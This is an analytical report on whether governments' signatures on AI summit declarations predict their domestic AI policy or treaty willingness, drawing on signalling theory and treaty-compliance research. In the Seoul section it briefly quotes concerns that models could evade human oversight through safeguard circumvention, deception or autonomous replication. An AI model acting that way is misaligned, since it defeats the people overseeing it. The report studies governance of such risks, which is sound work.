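# Summit endorsements of catastrophic AI risk and governments' domestic policy

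## What the summit declarations said and who signed them

Governments have held four international summits on artificial intelligence since November 2023: at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. They issued one or two joint texts at each, and many governments signed several. In the first, the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the European Union accepted that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The texts state what governments believe and intend, but none is legally binding.

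That leaves open whether a government's signature predicts what it later did at home, and whether it predicts that the government would accept a treaty limiting AI. The answers can differ, because a government may regulate its own AI companies strictly and still refuse to let foreigners inspect them, while one with no AI industry to lose may back a treaty without passing an AI law of its own.

In this report, frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large-scale harm from AI, for example through biological weapons, a cyberattack or the loss of human control over a system. A signatory is a state that has endorsed a given declaration and, unlike a party to a treaty, takes on no legal duty. A summit endorsement means only a signature on a non-binding summit text that acknowledges severe or catastrophic AI risk. Domestic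 follow-through is later action at home that fits the state's stated position on risk, such as a new institution, a budget or a binding rule. Treaty willingness is readiness to accept binding and checkable limits on AI under international law.

### Bletchley, November 2023

The UK convened the first summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, and attendance was by invitation. The summit's declaration, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), is mostly about subjects other than catastrophe, including housing, jobs, health, bias, privacy and the digital divide. The word "catastrophic" occurs once, where the signatories see "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most significant capabilities of frontier models. A government could have signed mainly for the passages on development and thought little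 about that sentence.

The signatories defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with some narrow systems that could cause harm. They set no threshold of computing power or test score. Read literally, the definition includes any model as capable as the best of November 2023, a much lower bar now than it was then. The signatories attributed the danger to deliberate misuse and to problems of control, where a system's behaviour departs from what people intended. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that frontier systems may amplify disinformation. They did not say how many deaths or how much damage would make serious harm catastrophic.

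The signatories' one domestic commitment was to build "risk-based policies" that ensure safety in light of these risks. Such policies would include more transparency from the companies that develop frontier AI, ways of evaluating and testing models, and more expertise and research inside government. But the declaration allows approaches to differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and it advises countries to consider regulation that is "pro-innovation and proportionate". A government could claim to have kept this promise by passing a strict safety law or by publishing some voluntary guidance. Because almost any action would meet the commitment, the declaration is a poor measure of domestic follow-through.

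The international part is a little firmer. The signatories resolved to support a network of scientific research on frontier AI safety and looked forward to meeting again in 2024. They also said that many AI risks are "best addressed through international cooperation". This is the closest the text comes to showing willingness to make a treaty, but the signatories wanted to cooperate through "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives" and did not promise to negotiate anything.

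Every government that attended the Bletchley Park summit signed its declaration. The list of "countries represented" at the end of the document is also the list of signatories, and the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that the countries attending agreed to the text. *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (James and Suleiman, 2023) reported that the United States and China were both among them. Because no attending government refused, signatories cannot be compared with refusers. A country's name on the list mainly shows that the UK had invited it, and a country missing from the list may have held the same view of the risk.

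The EU signed as a body, and the declaration's references to "governments" and "countries" include international organisations where they have the legal powers to act. Of the EU's 27 member states, only France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain also signed in their own names. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, the only later addition listed on the official page, which was last updated on 13 February 2025.

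### Seoul, May 2024

The second summit produced two main texts on successive days. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) reproduces both in full, along with an annex to the first.

On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the Seoul Declaration. The same eleven had met with ten AI companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, on the second day at Bletchley to discuss the testing of models, according to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The leaders wrote of a "broad range of risks" from AI, but neither the declaration nor its annex uses the word "severe" or "catastrophic". They supported efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. In the annex, a Statement of Intent on the science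 of AI safety, they declared a "shared ambition" to link these institutes in an international network.

The next day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU went a good deal further in the Seoul Ministerial Statement. They used "severe" where the Bletchley signatories had used "catastrophic", but they described the danger more exactly. A model might meaningfully help non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight through "safeguard circumvention, manipulation and deception, or autonomous replication and adaptation" without human approval. (Autonomous replication means that a system copies itself and keeps itself running.) An evaluator could in principle test a model for these abilities, but not for "catastrophic harm". However, the ministers did not include cybersecurity, a special worry at Bletchley,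 among their examples of severe risk, and they attached conditions throughout: the risks "could" arise, and they would be severe where developers lacked appropriate safeguards.

The ministers also recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models on the market in their own jurisdictions, and a growing role in promoting credible outside evaluation of dangerous models developed there. They planned to have their safety institutes share good practice and evaluation data, and they undertook to help identify the thresholds beyond which risks would count as severe. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* put the thresholds at the top of its announcement. Even these domestic undertakings are cautiously worded, with the verbs "recognize", "plan" and "acknowledge", and a framework might be a law or a set of guidelines.

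In Seoul, the larger group of countries agreed on the stronger language. The leaders of ten countries signed the milder text, while those ten countries and 17 others signed the ministers' statement.

Brazil, China and Ireland signed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Ministerial Statement, while Mexico and New Zealand signed only the Statement. Access Partnership, a consultancy, noted that China took part in the discussions but did not sign, and read this as a decision to abstain from a unified approach to AI governance. That may be right, but the summit documents do not record why any of the three countries did not sign, and the EU's signature at least covered Ireland.

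### Paris and New Delhi

After Bletchley, the hosts dropped "safety" from the summit titles. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and the list of signatories grew to 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The English text of the Paris statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), has one short paragraph on safety. In it, the signatories commended Bletchley and Seoul, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". The text does not mention frontier AI or severe or catastrophic risk.

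Their practical plans were instead for a platform to support AI in the public interest, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on jobs. They also reaffirmed a commitment to start a global dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel, both of which the United Nations had already agreed to. A footnote in the French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), limits the statement to civilian uses of AI and describes this as the practice of earlier summits.

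Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources described the Paris statement as building on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations (*Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, 2025). The statement does follow from them diplomatically, but it omits their central claim about risk.

The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris statement. Reuters reported that Washington gave no immediate explanation and that a spokesperson for the British prime minister said the UK would join only initiatives in its national interest. Another British spokesperson complained that the statement had too little practical content and too little on global governance, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. The statement did not contain the Bletchley position on catastrophic risk, so neither refusal can count as a retreat from that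 position.

The EU's handling of the Paris statement shows how little a signature of this kind requires. The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments meet, classed the statement as a non-binding instrument. The Council's notice *End of written procedure* (2025) shows that the vote opened on 5 February and closed on the evening of 6 February, with every delegation in favour.

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, and this time the United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed the declaration. Fortune, in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), counted 88 countries and international organisations and called the agreement nonbinding. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). India's Ministry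 of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers: 90 states, including Russia, Iran and Cuba, plus the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

The words "risk", "safety" and "frontier" do not appear in the New Delhi text. The Bletchley signatories called a deeper understanding of the potential risks "especially urgent" in 2023, whereas the New Delhi signatories noted in 2026 that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" of AI "remains important". Governments could endorse the New Delhi text without changing any domestic policy. They recognised industry-led voluntary measures and policy frameworks that enable innovation, and otherwise took note of voluntary initiatives on access to AI, skills, science and energy efficiency.

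The texts alone can't settle whether governments stopped believing in severe risk between 2024 and 2026, but a change of belief is not the most likely explanation. Of the 27 countries in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, 21 signed in Paris nine months later, and it is hard to believe that all 21 had stopped worrying about biological weapons by then. The later summits had different hosts and themes, and their texts were meant for two or three times as many countries, which would be enough to explain the change in the texts.

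### Which Bletchley countries signed again

The table shows which later texts each of the 28 original Bletchley countries endorsed. The Paris column follows the list that France and Canada published. HCAMag reported 64 signatories, four more than that list includes, so a "no" in the Paris column means only that the country is not on the published list.

| Bletchley country | Seoul Declaration (2024) | Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Paris statement (2025) | New Delhi declaration (2026) |
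|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Brazil | no | no | yes | yes |
| Canada | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Chile | no | yes | yes | yes |
| China | no | no | yes | yes |
| France | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Germany | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| India | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Indonesia | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Ireland | no | no | yes | yes |
| Israel | no | yes | no | yes |
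| Italy | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Japan | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Kenya | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Netherlands | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Nigeria | no | yes | yes | no |
| Philippines | no | yes | no | yes |
| Rwanda | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Saudi Arabia | no | yes | no | yes |
| Singapore | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| South Korea | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Spain | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Switzerland | no | yes | yes | yes |
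| Türkiye | no | yes | no | no |
| Ukraine | no | yes | yes | yes |
| United Arab Emirates | no | yes | yes | yes |
| United Kingdom | yes | yes | no | yes |
| United States | yes | yes | no | yes |
| **Total** | **10** | **25** | **22** | **26** |

Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed all the documents. But the number of "yes" entries is a poor way to rank governments, because only the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement acknowledge severe or catastrophic risk. Thirty states have endorsed at least one of these two (the 28 Bletchley signatories, New Zealand and Mexico), and 26 have endorsed both. China and Brazil have each endorsed one, while Türkiye, which looks like the least committed country in the table, has endorsed both.

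The governments did not promise in any of the texts to negotiate binding limits on AI. The Seoul ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which are binding but concern weapons. The New Delhi signatories undertook to cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty". Any evidence that these governments were willing to accept a treaty on AI therefore has to come from what they did elsewhere.

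## When a signature tells you something about a government

The governments that signed at Bletchley and Seoul promised little and face no penalty for breaking their word. Other states can still learn something from a signature, but only if governments that take catastrophic risk seriously are more likely to sign than those that do not. Economists and political scientists study such inferences in signalling theory. A sender knows something that a receiver does not and says or does something, and the receiver draws a conclusion and acts on it.

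Sobel's survey *Signaling Games* (2007) defines two extreme kinds of equilibrium. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which no player gains by changing course alone. In a separating equilibrium, each type of sender behaves differently, so the receiver learns the sender's type. In a pooling equilibrium, all types behave alike, so the receiver learns nothing. The signature at Bletchley was a case of pooling, since nobody there refused to sign.

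### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make and later go back on without penalty, and a summit endorsement comes close to it. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argued in *Cheap Talk* that such statements can still be informative, because people act on what they hear, and a misinformed listener may do something that hurts the speaker too. In their example, the company Rayco wants to put Sally in a demanding job if her ability is high and in an undemanding one if it is low. If an able Sally would be bored in the undemanding job and a less able Sally would struggle in the demanding one, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can ask her. But if Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability because it pays better, she will claim high ability either way, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

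Which of the two Sallies a signatory resembles depends on what it gains by seeming worried. Partners might reward a government that seems worried with an invitation to the next summit, early access to test results and a reputation for responsibility. A government that doubts AI poses a catastrophic risk wants those things too, so it also signs, and its partners learn nothing from the signature about whether it is worried. Sobel states the general rule: if messages have no direct consequences for the sender, and every type of sender ranks the receiver's possible responses in the same order, the messages cannot convey anything.

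Signatures would be more informative if some governments preferred to look unworried, perhaps because they were courting AI companies that dislike regulation. Signing would hurt such a government slightly, so it might decline. No government at Bletchley declined, which suggests either that few of those invited had this preference in 2023 or that signing would have done them very little harm.

Farrell and Rabin also describe a "babbling" equilibrium, in which listeners ignore everything and speakers, knowing this, say whatever they like. It exists in every cheap-talk game, but they thought it absurd when people share a language and have no motive to deceive. In their view, a sensible listener starts from the literal meaning of the words and then asks why the speaker would want others to believe them. It is reasonable to read a summit declaration the same way.

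### How much a mildly exaggerating government can convey

Most governments probably fall between the two Sallies. They would like to seem somewhat more worried than they are, but not much more, because partners would then expect them to do things they don't want to do. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel worked out how much such a sender can convey, and a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare derives the simplest case step by step.

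When the model is applied to AI, a government's true concern about catastrophic risk lies on a scale from 0 to 1, and its partners think every point on the scale equally likely. The partners must decide how far to rely on this government, for instance how much sensitive safety information to share with it, and they want their decision to match its true concern exactly. The government wants them to go a little further, by an amount *b*, which is 0.1 in this example. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and its own ideal. The partners know *b* but not the government's true concern.

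Exact reports cannot work here. If partners believed the government's number, a government at 0.3 would report 0.4. If they subtracted 0.1 from every report, the same government would report 0.5, and each larger correction would lead to a larger exaggeration.

The government can, however, use vaguer words. Suppose it says only "low" when its concern is below some cut-off *x* and "high" when it is above. Partners who hear "low" will guess the middle of the lower range, *x*/2, and those who hear "high" will guess the middle of the upper range, (1 + *x*)/2. A government exactly at the cut-off must be indifferent between the two words, or some governments near it would want to switch. Its ideal decision, *x* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two guesses, which gives *x* = 1/2 − 2*b*. When *b* is 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and partners will act on 0.15 when they hear "low" and on 0.65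 when they hear "high". The government at 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it has no reason to misreport.

A third word would not tell partners more. In this model each range must be longer than the one below it by 4*b*, or 0.4, so three ranges would add up to more than 1.2, but their total length can't exceed 1. Partners can therefore learn only "low" or "high". A third word becomes possible only when *b* is below 1/12, and when *b* is 0.25 or more, partners learn nothing even from two words.

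Hearing only "low" or "high" still helps the partners, reducing their average squared error from about 0.083 with no communication to about 0.031. The government gains too, because it also prefers a better-informed decision. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that a sender and receiver can convey more the closer their interests are. Their original proof contained mistakes, but Kono and Kandori (2021) supplied a correct one in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*.

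In the example, a government that says "low" reveals much more about itself than one that says "high", because 70% of governments say "high" and a government at 0.31 uses the same word as one at 0.99. If summit endorsements work like this, an outsider learns little from a long list of signatories and more from a refusal.

The Bletchley Declaration might then be vague because governments with a mild motive to exaggerate could not credibly be more precise. A simpler explanation is that 28 countries and the EU had to agree on one text, whereas in the model a single sender chooses its own words. The model also assumes that the partners know the size of *b*, because partners who do not know how much a government exaggerates cannot tell how much to discount its statements.

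Governments could convey more if they had to rank their concerns. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The buyer would ignore praise for both goods but can believe the seller about which is better, because the seller has no stake in which one the buyer takes. In his example, the comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. The Bletchley signatories endorsed the whole list of concerns without having to rank them.

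### Promises about what a government will do

The Bletchley signatories also said they intended to build risk-based policies at home. Farrell and Rabin use two tests for statements of intention. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if, once others believe it, the speaker has a reason to follow through.

A promise to cooperate can be neither self-committing nor self-signalling. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose high or low effort in a joint project. They get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if neither does. If only one works hard, that person gets 5 and the other gets 8. Each does better with low effort whatever the other does, so a promise of high effort is not self-committing. It isn't self-signalling either, because each wants the other to work hard whether or not they plan to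 work hard themselves.

Suppose governments believe that strict AI rules slow down their own companies while the whole world shares the safety benefit. Then each will promise to regulate and none will do it. But each would still be better off if all of them regulated than if none did, so they would all gain from an enforceable agreement. A government could sign a summit text, pass no law, and still sincerely support a binding treaty. Domestic inaction is therefore weak evidence that a government would reject one.

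Farrell and Rabin discuss a more hopeful case, the game theorist Robert Aumann's version of the stag hunt. Two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and between 7 and 8 if they settle for rabbits, but a hunter who goes after a stag alone gets nothing. A promise to hunt stag is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag will do so too. It is not self-signalling, because a hunter who plans to catch rabbits also does better if the other hunts stag. Aumann concluded that the promise would not be credible. Farrell and Rabin took this argument seriously but suspected that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate. If governments would regulate provided that others did, a summit could help by making each more confident that the others would regulate.

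Governments may face different incentives. One with no frontier AI developers loses little by regulating first, so its promise to do so is easy to keep and is little evidence of how worried it is.

### Signals with a price

A costly signal is an act that an insincere government would find too burdensome to copy. In the economist Michael Spence's classic example, employers can infer ability from a degree because studying is easier for able people. A heavy burden is not enough by itself, because the signal must also be more worthwhile for sincere governments than for insincere ones.

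Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government loses 5 points in lobbying trouble and lost support if it passes a frontier law, a binding rule that puts safety duties on developers of frontier AI. It gains 3 points from a reputation for seriousness. A serious government also values the added safety at 4 points, while an insincere one values it at 0. The serious government gains 2 points by passing the law and the insincere one would lose 2, so only the serious one passes it. If a signature alone is enough to earn the reputation, both governments gain 3 points by signing, so both sign and the signature doesn't show which one is serious.

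In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds of costly signal that leaders can use to convince rivals they will stand firm. A leader can sink costs by spending resources in advance, for example by mobilising troops, or tie hands by creating "audience costs" that the leader will face later, usually from voters, for failing to follow through. For AI, founding and staffing a safety institute is mainly a sunk cost. A public promise of a law by a fixed date ties a government's hands, provided that someone at home will punish it for failing to deliver.

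Leaders in the equilibria of Fearon's model never bluff by sending either kind of signal and then backing down, and on average they do better by tying hands. Fearon noted as a puzzle that real leaders sometimes bluff, even though the model's logic against bluffing seems plausible. So even a signal that looks costly may mislead, and a costless signature offers much less protection against bluffing.

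A small cost may not make a signal much more credible. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* tested four kinds of costly signal in experiments, including both of Fearon's. Each could make a sender more credible when its cost was high, but Quek reported an effect at low cost for only one, which was not one of Fearon's. Kartik's *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (2003) added a second channel, in which misreporting is costly, to the Sobel and Crawford model. As the cost of misreporting shrinks, the model approaches pure cheap talk. By this logic, if breaking a commitment would bring only a day of bad headlines, partners can infer little more from the signature than if breaking it would bring none.

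Joining an institution can also be a signal. Martin (2017), in *International institutions*, argued that such bodies have limited power to punish members who break their word, which makes them weak commitment devices. But they can set demanding conditions for entry, and a state that meets them shows that it expects to gain from cooperating. She cites, among other cases, the World Trade Organization, where applicants make concessions before they join. The summit hosts set no such conditions, so a government could sign without first passing a law or opening an institute.

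Some evidence of seriousness is also easy to check. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can prove skill by playing but cannot prove a lack of it. If everyone agrees that more skill is better, the best players will perform, then the next best will perform to avoid being mistaken for worse ones, and so on until only the weakest don't play. Similarly, a government can show its laws, budgets and staff numbers, so a signatory that points only to its signature probably has nothing better to show. The argument is weaker for AI than for the piano, because some governments think strict rules are a mistake and would not be embarrassed to lack them.

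### How much one signature should change an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which to adjust a starting estimate, based on how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose that 30% of governments are serious about catastrophic risk, meaning that they will act on it at home, and that 95% of these would sign a declaration. Suppose also that 80% of the others would sign, because signing is pleasant and requires no sacrifice. Out of 1,000 governments, 285 of the 300 serious ones would sign, as would 560 of the other 700. Serious governments would then make up 285 of the 845 signatories, so learning that a government signed raises the probability that it is serious from 30% to about 34%.

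Now suppose that the declaration places a real burden on its signatories, and only 10% of the governments that aren't serious would sign it. Then 70 of them sign, along with the same 285 serious governments, and about 80% of the signatories are serious. The table gives these two cases and two more.

| Share of the others that would sign | Chance that a signatory is serious | Chance that a refuser is serious |
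|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30% | 30% |
| 80% | 34% | 10% |
| 40% | 50% | 3% |
| 10% | 80% | 2% |

The result depends almost entirely on what share of unserious governments would sign, which cannot be determined from the number of signatures. If 80% of them would, a refusal is much stronger evidence than a signature, since it lowers the estimated chance that a government is serious from 30% to about 10%. If they sign as readily as serious governments, as in the top row, neither signing nor refusing is informative, and Bletchley was close to this case.

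The starting estimate matters too, and it is probably lower for treaty willingness than for domestic action. Suppose only 5% of governments would accept binding limits on AI, and that 95% of those governments and 10% of the others sign. Then a third of the signatories would accept such limits. If the declaration requires nothing of its signatories and 80% of the others sign, the figure is about 6%. A signature can therefore be fair evidence that a government will pass a law but poor evidence that it wants a treaty.

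### Screening and constraint

Even if signatories later act more often than other states, the signature may not be the reason. The promise may screen states, meaning that those that sign would have acted anyway. Or it may constrain them, meaning that it changes what they do after signing. Martin cites an article on this question by the political scientist Jana von Stein, "Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?"

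Suppose 15 of 20 signatories pass a frontier law within three years and only 5 of 20 non-signatories do. All 15 might have planned their laws before the summit and signed because the text suited them. Or ten of them might have had no plans, signed for the publicity, and then passed a law because their own officials, journalists and allies kept asking about the endorsement. Both explanations fit the same counts, so those 40 outcomes alone can't show which is right.

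If signatories act more often than other governments, a forecaster can use the signature as a predictor without knowing whether signing leads governments to act or only reveals which ones already intended to. The difference matters to a diplomat deciding whether to press a reluctant government to sign. If signing only reveals intentions, the extra signature would achieve nothing, and it would make the list a worse predictor by adding a government that had no intention of acting.

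Timing helps to tell screening from constraint, since a law that a government drafted before the summit cannot be an effect of it. It also helps to look at governments that signed reluctantly, and at states that resembled the signatories but had no chance to sign. Some states that the UK did not invite to Bletchley may fit, and they make a better comparison than a state that refused. Researchers have tried to separate screening from constraint for treaties in other fields, where the records are longer.

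### How a free signature could become expensive

A signature that has no immediate consequences for a leader could have them later, most directly through voters. If voters care about AI risk and notice that a leader broke a promise to act, they can punish the leader, so the signature constrains what the leader does. This requires voters who remember the promise, and a free press and elections that let them act on it, which some signatories lack. Few voters anywhere are likely to choose a party for its record on a summit declaration. Penalties from voters, known as audience costs, are also hard to measure, because leaders who expect them avoid making promises they might break.

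Publicity can even make promises less informative. *Pledge-and-Review, Domestic Politics, and Global Public Goods Provision* (Melnick 2025) models agreements in which leaders announce voluntary plans, as under the Paris climate agreement. An international organisation publishes the plans, each leader then decides how much effort to make, and voters see both. Voters cannot tell leaders who share the public's interest from those who serve special interests. Because ambitious pledges look good to voters, the second kind copy the first. In equilibrium, both kinds pledge ambitiously equally often, so voters learn nothing from the pledges, and leaders who share the public's interest have to prove it through effort. Countries make no more effort than they would without the organisation. Summit signatories all endorse the same text, which makes copying even easier than in the model, where leaders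 write their own pledges.

Rhetorical entrapment, where others hold a government to its own words, does not depend on voters. Opposition parties, campaigners, civil servants or foreign partners quote the declaration back at ministers, who must then act, explain the delay, or admit that they did not mean it. A government that signed without much thought may find acting easier than the alternatives, so entrapment can constrain even a government that was insincere when it signed. But critics need a commitment specific enough that they can show it was broken, and the Bletchley promise of "risk-based policies" is too loose for that. The Seoul ministers' undertaking to help identify thresholds for severe risk is easier to quote against them, because critics can check whether a threshold exists.

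Foreign partners may also remember broken promises. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) describes Anne Sartori's argument that states' threats gain credibility because states need to protect their reputations for later bargaining. The same could apply to promises if the same governments meet every year and keep track of which promises are kept.

All these pressures weaken when the government changes. Voters who would punish one leader for a broken promise have no grievance against a successor who never made it, and a successor who campaigned against the policy may win credit for dropping it. The state is still formally a signatory, but the signature reflected the views of the ministers in office at the time. Laws and institutions last longer because repealing or closing them takes time and attracts opposition. A new government can stop further spending but can't undo what the old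 one spent.

### What to expect of signatories

If summit endorsements were cheap talk, signatories should keep the promises that are easy to keep, such as holding meetings, publishing reports and joining networks, because even an insincere government would do these things for the goodwill. Promises that cost money or burden companies should lapse. After a change of government, policy should shift to whatever the new ministers prefer. The table compares these predictions with the different ones that follow from screening and constraint.

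| What happens | Cheap talk | Screening | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free promises | kept | kept | kept |
| Costly promises | lapse, and signatories act no more often than similar non-signatories | signatories keep them more often, largely through plans older than the summit | signatories keep them more often, through plans made after signing |
| A reluctant government signs | no change | no change | it begins to act |
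| A new government with other views takes office | policy resets | policy resets | some of the policy survives, or the new government pays a visible price for dropping it |

A kept promise is evidence only if it was hard to keep, since the top row of the table is the same in every column. The third row is the best test of whether signing constrains a government, and the fourth is nearly as good, but neither situation is common. A government that acts after signing may also have had other reasons, such as a scandal or a new and more capable model. The cheap-talk explanation would be hard to defend if governments that had opposed binding rules before a summit passed them afterwards, and if successors from rival parties left those rules in place.

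## How well earlier international promises predicted policy in other fields

Governments comply with most of the treaties they join. In the 1990s the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes, the political scientist Oran Young and others argued that states do so without much threat of punishment, and that most failures have innocent causes such as ambiguous text, a shortage of money and staff, or a change in circumstances. If these scholars were right, it matters little that the Bletchley signatories face no penalty for breaking their commitments.

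### Why a good record of compliance can mislead

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that governments mostly comply with treaties but argue that they may only be promising what they would have done anyway. They imagine a school district that has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. A school board member hears equally few mistakes at concerts there and in a rival district that has cut nothing, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked the possibility that her orchestras switched to easier music. Governments also choose what to attempt, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

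Counting kept promises therefore isn't enough. Downs and colleagues also consider a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what states would have done, so the researchers suggest estimating it from conditions at signing or from the earlier trend. By this standard some famous agreements look shallow. SALT II, an arms control treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, would have let the two sides increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70%.

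They use a model of tariffs to show why deeper promises are harder to keep. Two countries each charge a 100% tariff when they do not cooperate. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would gain more in the short run by cheating while the other complied. As the cuts get deeper, this temptation grows faster than the treaty's benefits. At an interest rate of 5% per period, the threat of suspending cooperation for two periods after cheating is enough to secure a tariff cut of 5%. Larger cuts need longer suspensions, and even the threat of ending cooperation permanently cannot secure a cut of more than about 37%. Summit signatories face no suspension, so in this model they would keep only the promises they had no incentive to break.

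The historical evidence for the argument is suggestive, but Downs and colleagues chose cases to illustrate it instead of drawing a sample. In the Mediterranean, governments reached consensus on a pollution plan by removing any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution increased. In trade, governments that wanted deeper commitments also strengthened enforcement. Under the old trade agreement, the GATT, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, whereas a World Trade Organization ruling stands unless the members unanimously reject it. Downs and colleagues concede that states have made some deep agreements with little enforcement, such as the START treaty, which cut the nuclear warheads it covered by about 40%. But they doubt that START was as deep as it looks, because its baseline came from the plans of the Soviet Union, which had ceased to exist.

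The political scientist Ronald Mitchell's work on oil tankers offers a useful case for judging summit texts. From 1954 to 1978 governments limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit. In 1978 negotiators began to require separate tanks for ballast water, to keep the water from mixing with oil. The tanks were expensive, but almost all owners installed them. An inspector in port can see whether a ship has the tanks, while a discharge in mid-ocean is hard to trace. A port could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. The goal of the rules stayed the same, but compliance improved when the promise became easy to check and expensive to break.

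### The dispute over the IMF's Article VIII

To learn whether a promise itself changes behaviour, researchers need to study many countries, only some of which made the promise. They can do this with members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A member that accepts Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty promises, among other things, not to restrict payments for current international transactions. For example, if a local firm owes money for imports, the authorities must let it obtain the foreign currency to pay. Acceptance is voluntary but permanent. The IMF offers no direct reward for accepting and rarely punishes violations, but it publishes data on members' restrictions, so researchers can tell who kept the promise.

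Many governments that accepted Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement broke their promise not to restrict payments. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that the Dominican Republic restricted payments in all 31 years from 1967 to 1997, although the promise bound it throughout. Another group of 38 countries always kept the promise. She also compared 133 countries over an average of about 20 years each, allowing for economic conditions such as growth, reserves and swings in the terms of trade. A country that had not accepted Article VIII had an estimated 87% chance of restricting payments, against 69% for an otherwise identical country that had. The difference was largest, at 27 percentage points, two years after a country had last imposed restrictions, and had almost vanished by the sixth year.

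Simmons attributed the effect to reputation with investors and traders, who can take their business elsewhere. She found little sign that the IMF enforced the rule, since countries that borrowed from it were more likely to impose restrictions. Among countries that had accepted the article, those with a strong domestic commitment to the rule of law were much less likely to violate it. The estimated probability of a violation was 45 percentage points lower for a country one standard deviation above the average on a six-point rule-of-law scale than for one the same distance below it. Democracy made almost no difference. Governments were more likely to accept the article when others in their region had done so, and more likely to break it when others in the region were restricting payments.

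Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data. Countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26% of yearly observations (350 of 1,354), compared with 76% (1,326 of 1,746) for countries that had not. Much of this gap opened before governments made the promise. Among countries that eventually accepted, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over roughly the last four years before acceptance. The IMF encouraged this order by pressing members to remove their restrictions first and generally urging them to accept the article only once they had largely done so.

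Economic statistics can't capture every reason for accepting the article, such as how strongly a finance minister believes in open markets. Von Stein therefore estimated three linked equations. The first predicts whether a country accepts, and the other two predict whether it restricts payments, one for countries that have accepted and one for the rest. If countries that accept despite unfavorable measured circumstances also restrict less than those circumstances would suggest, some unmeasured motive probably lies behind both decisions. She found this pattern among the countries that had accepted, where the correlation between the unexplained parts of the two decisions was −0.53. Among the rest, the correlation was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

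After von Stein allowed for such motives, accepting Article VIII reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them and by almost nothing later. Screening accounted for 31% to 95% of the effect that a standard analysis would credit to the promise. She concluded that the article mainly screens countries, because qualifying for it takes enough political effort to deter governments that do not intend to comply.

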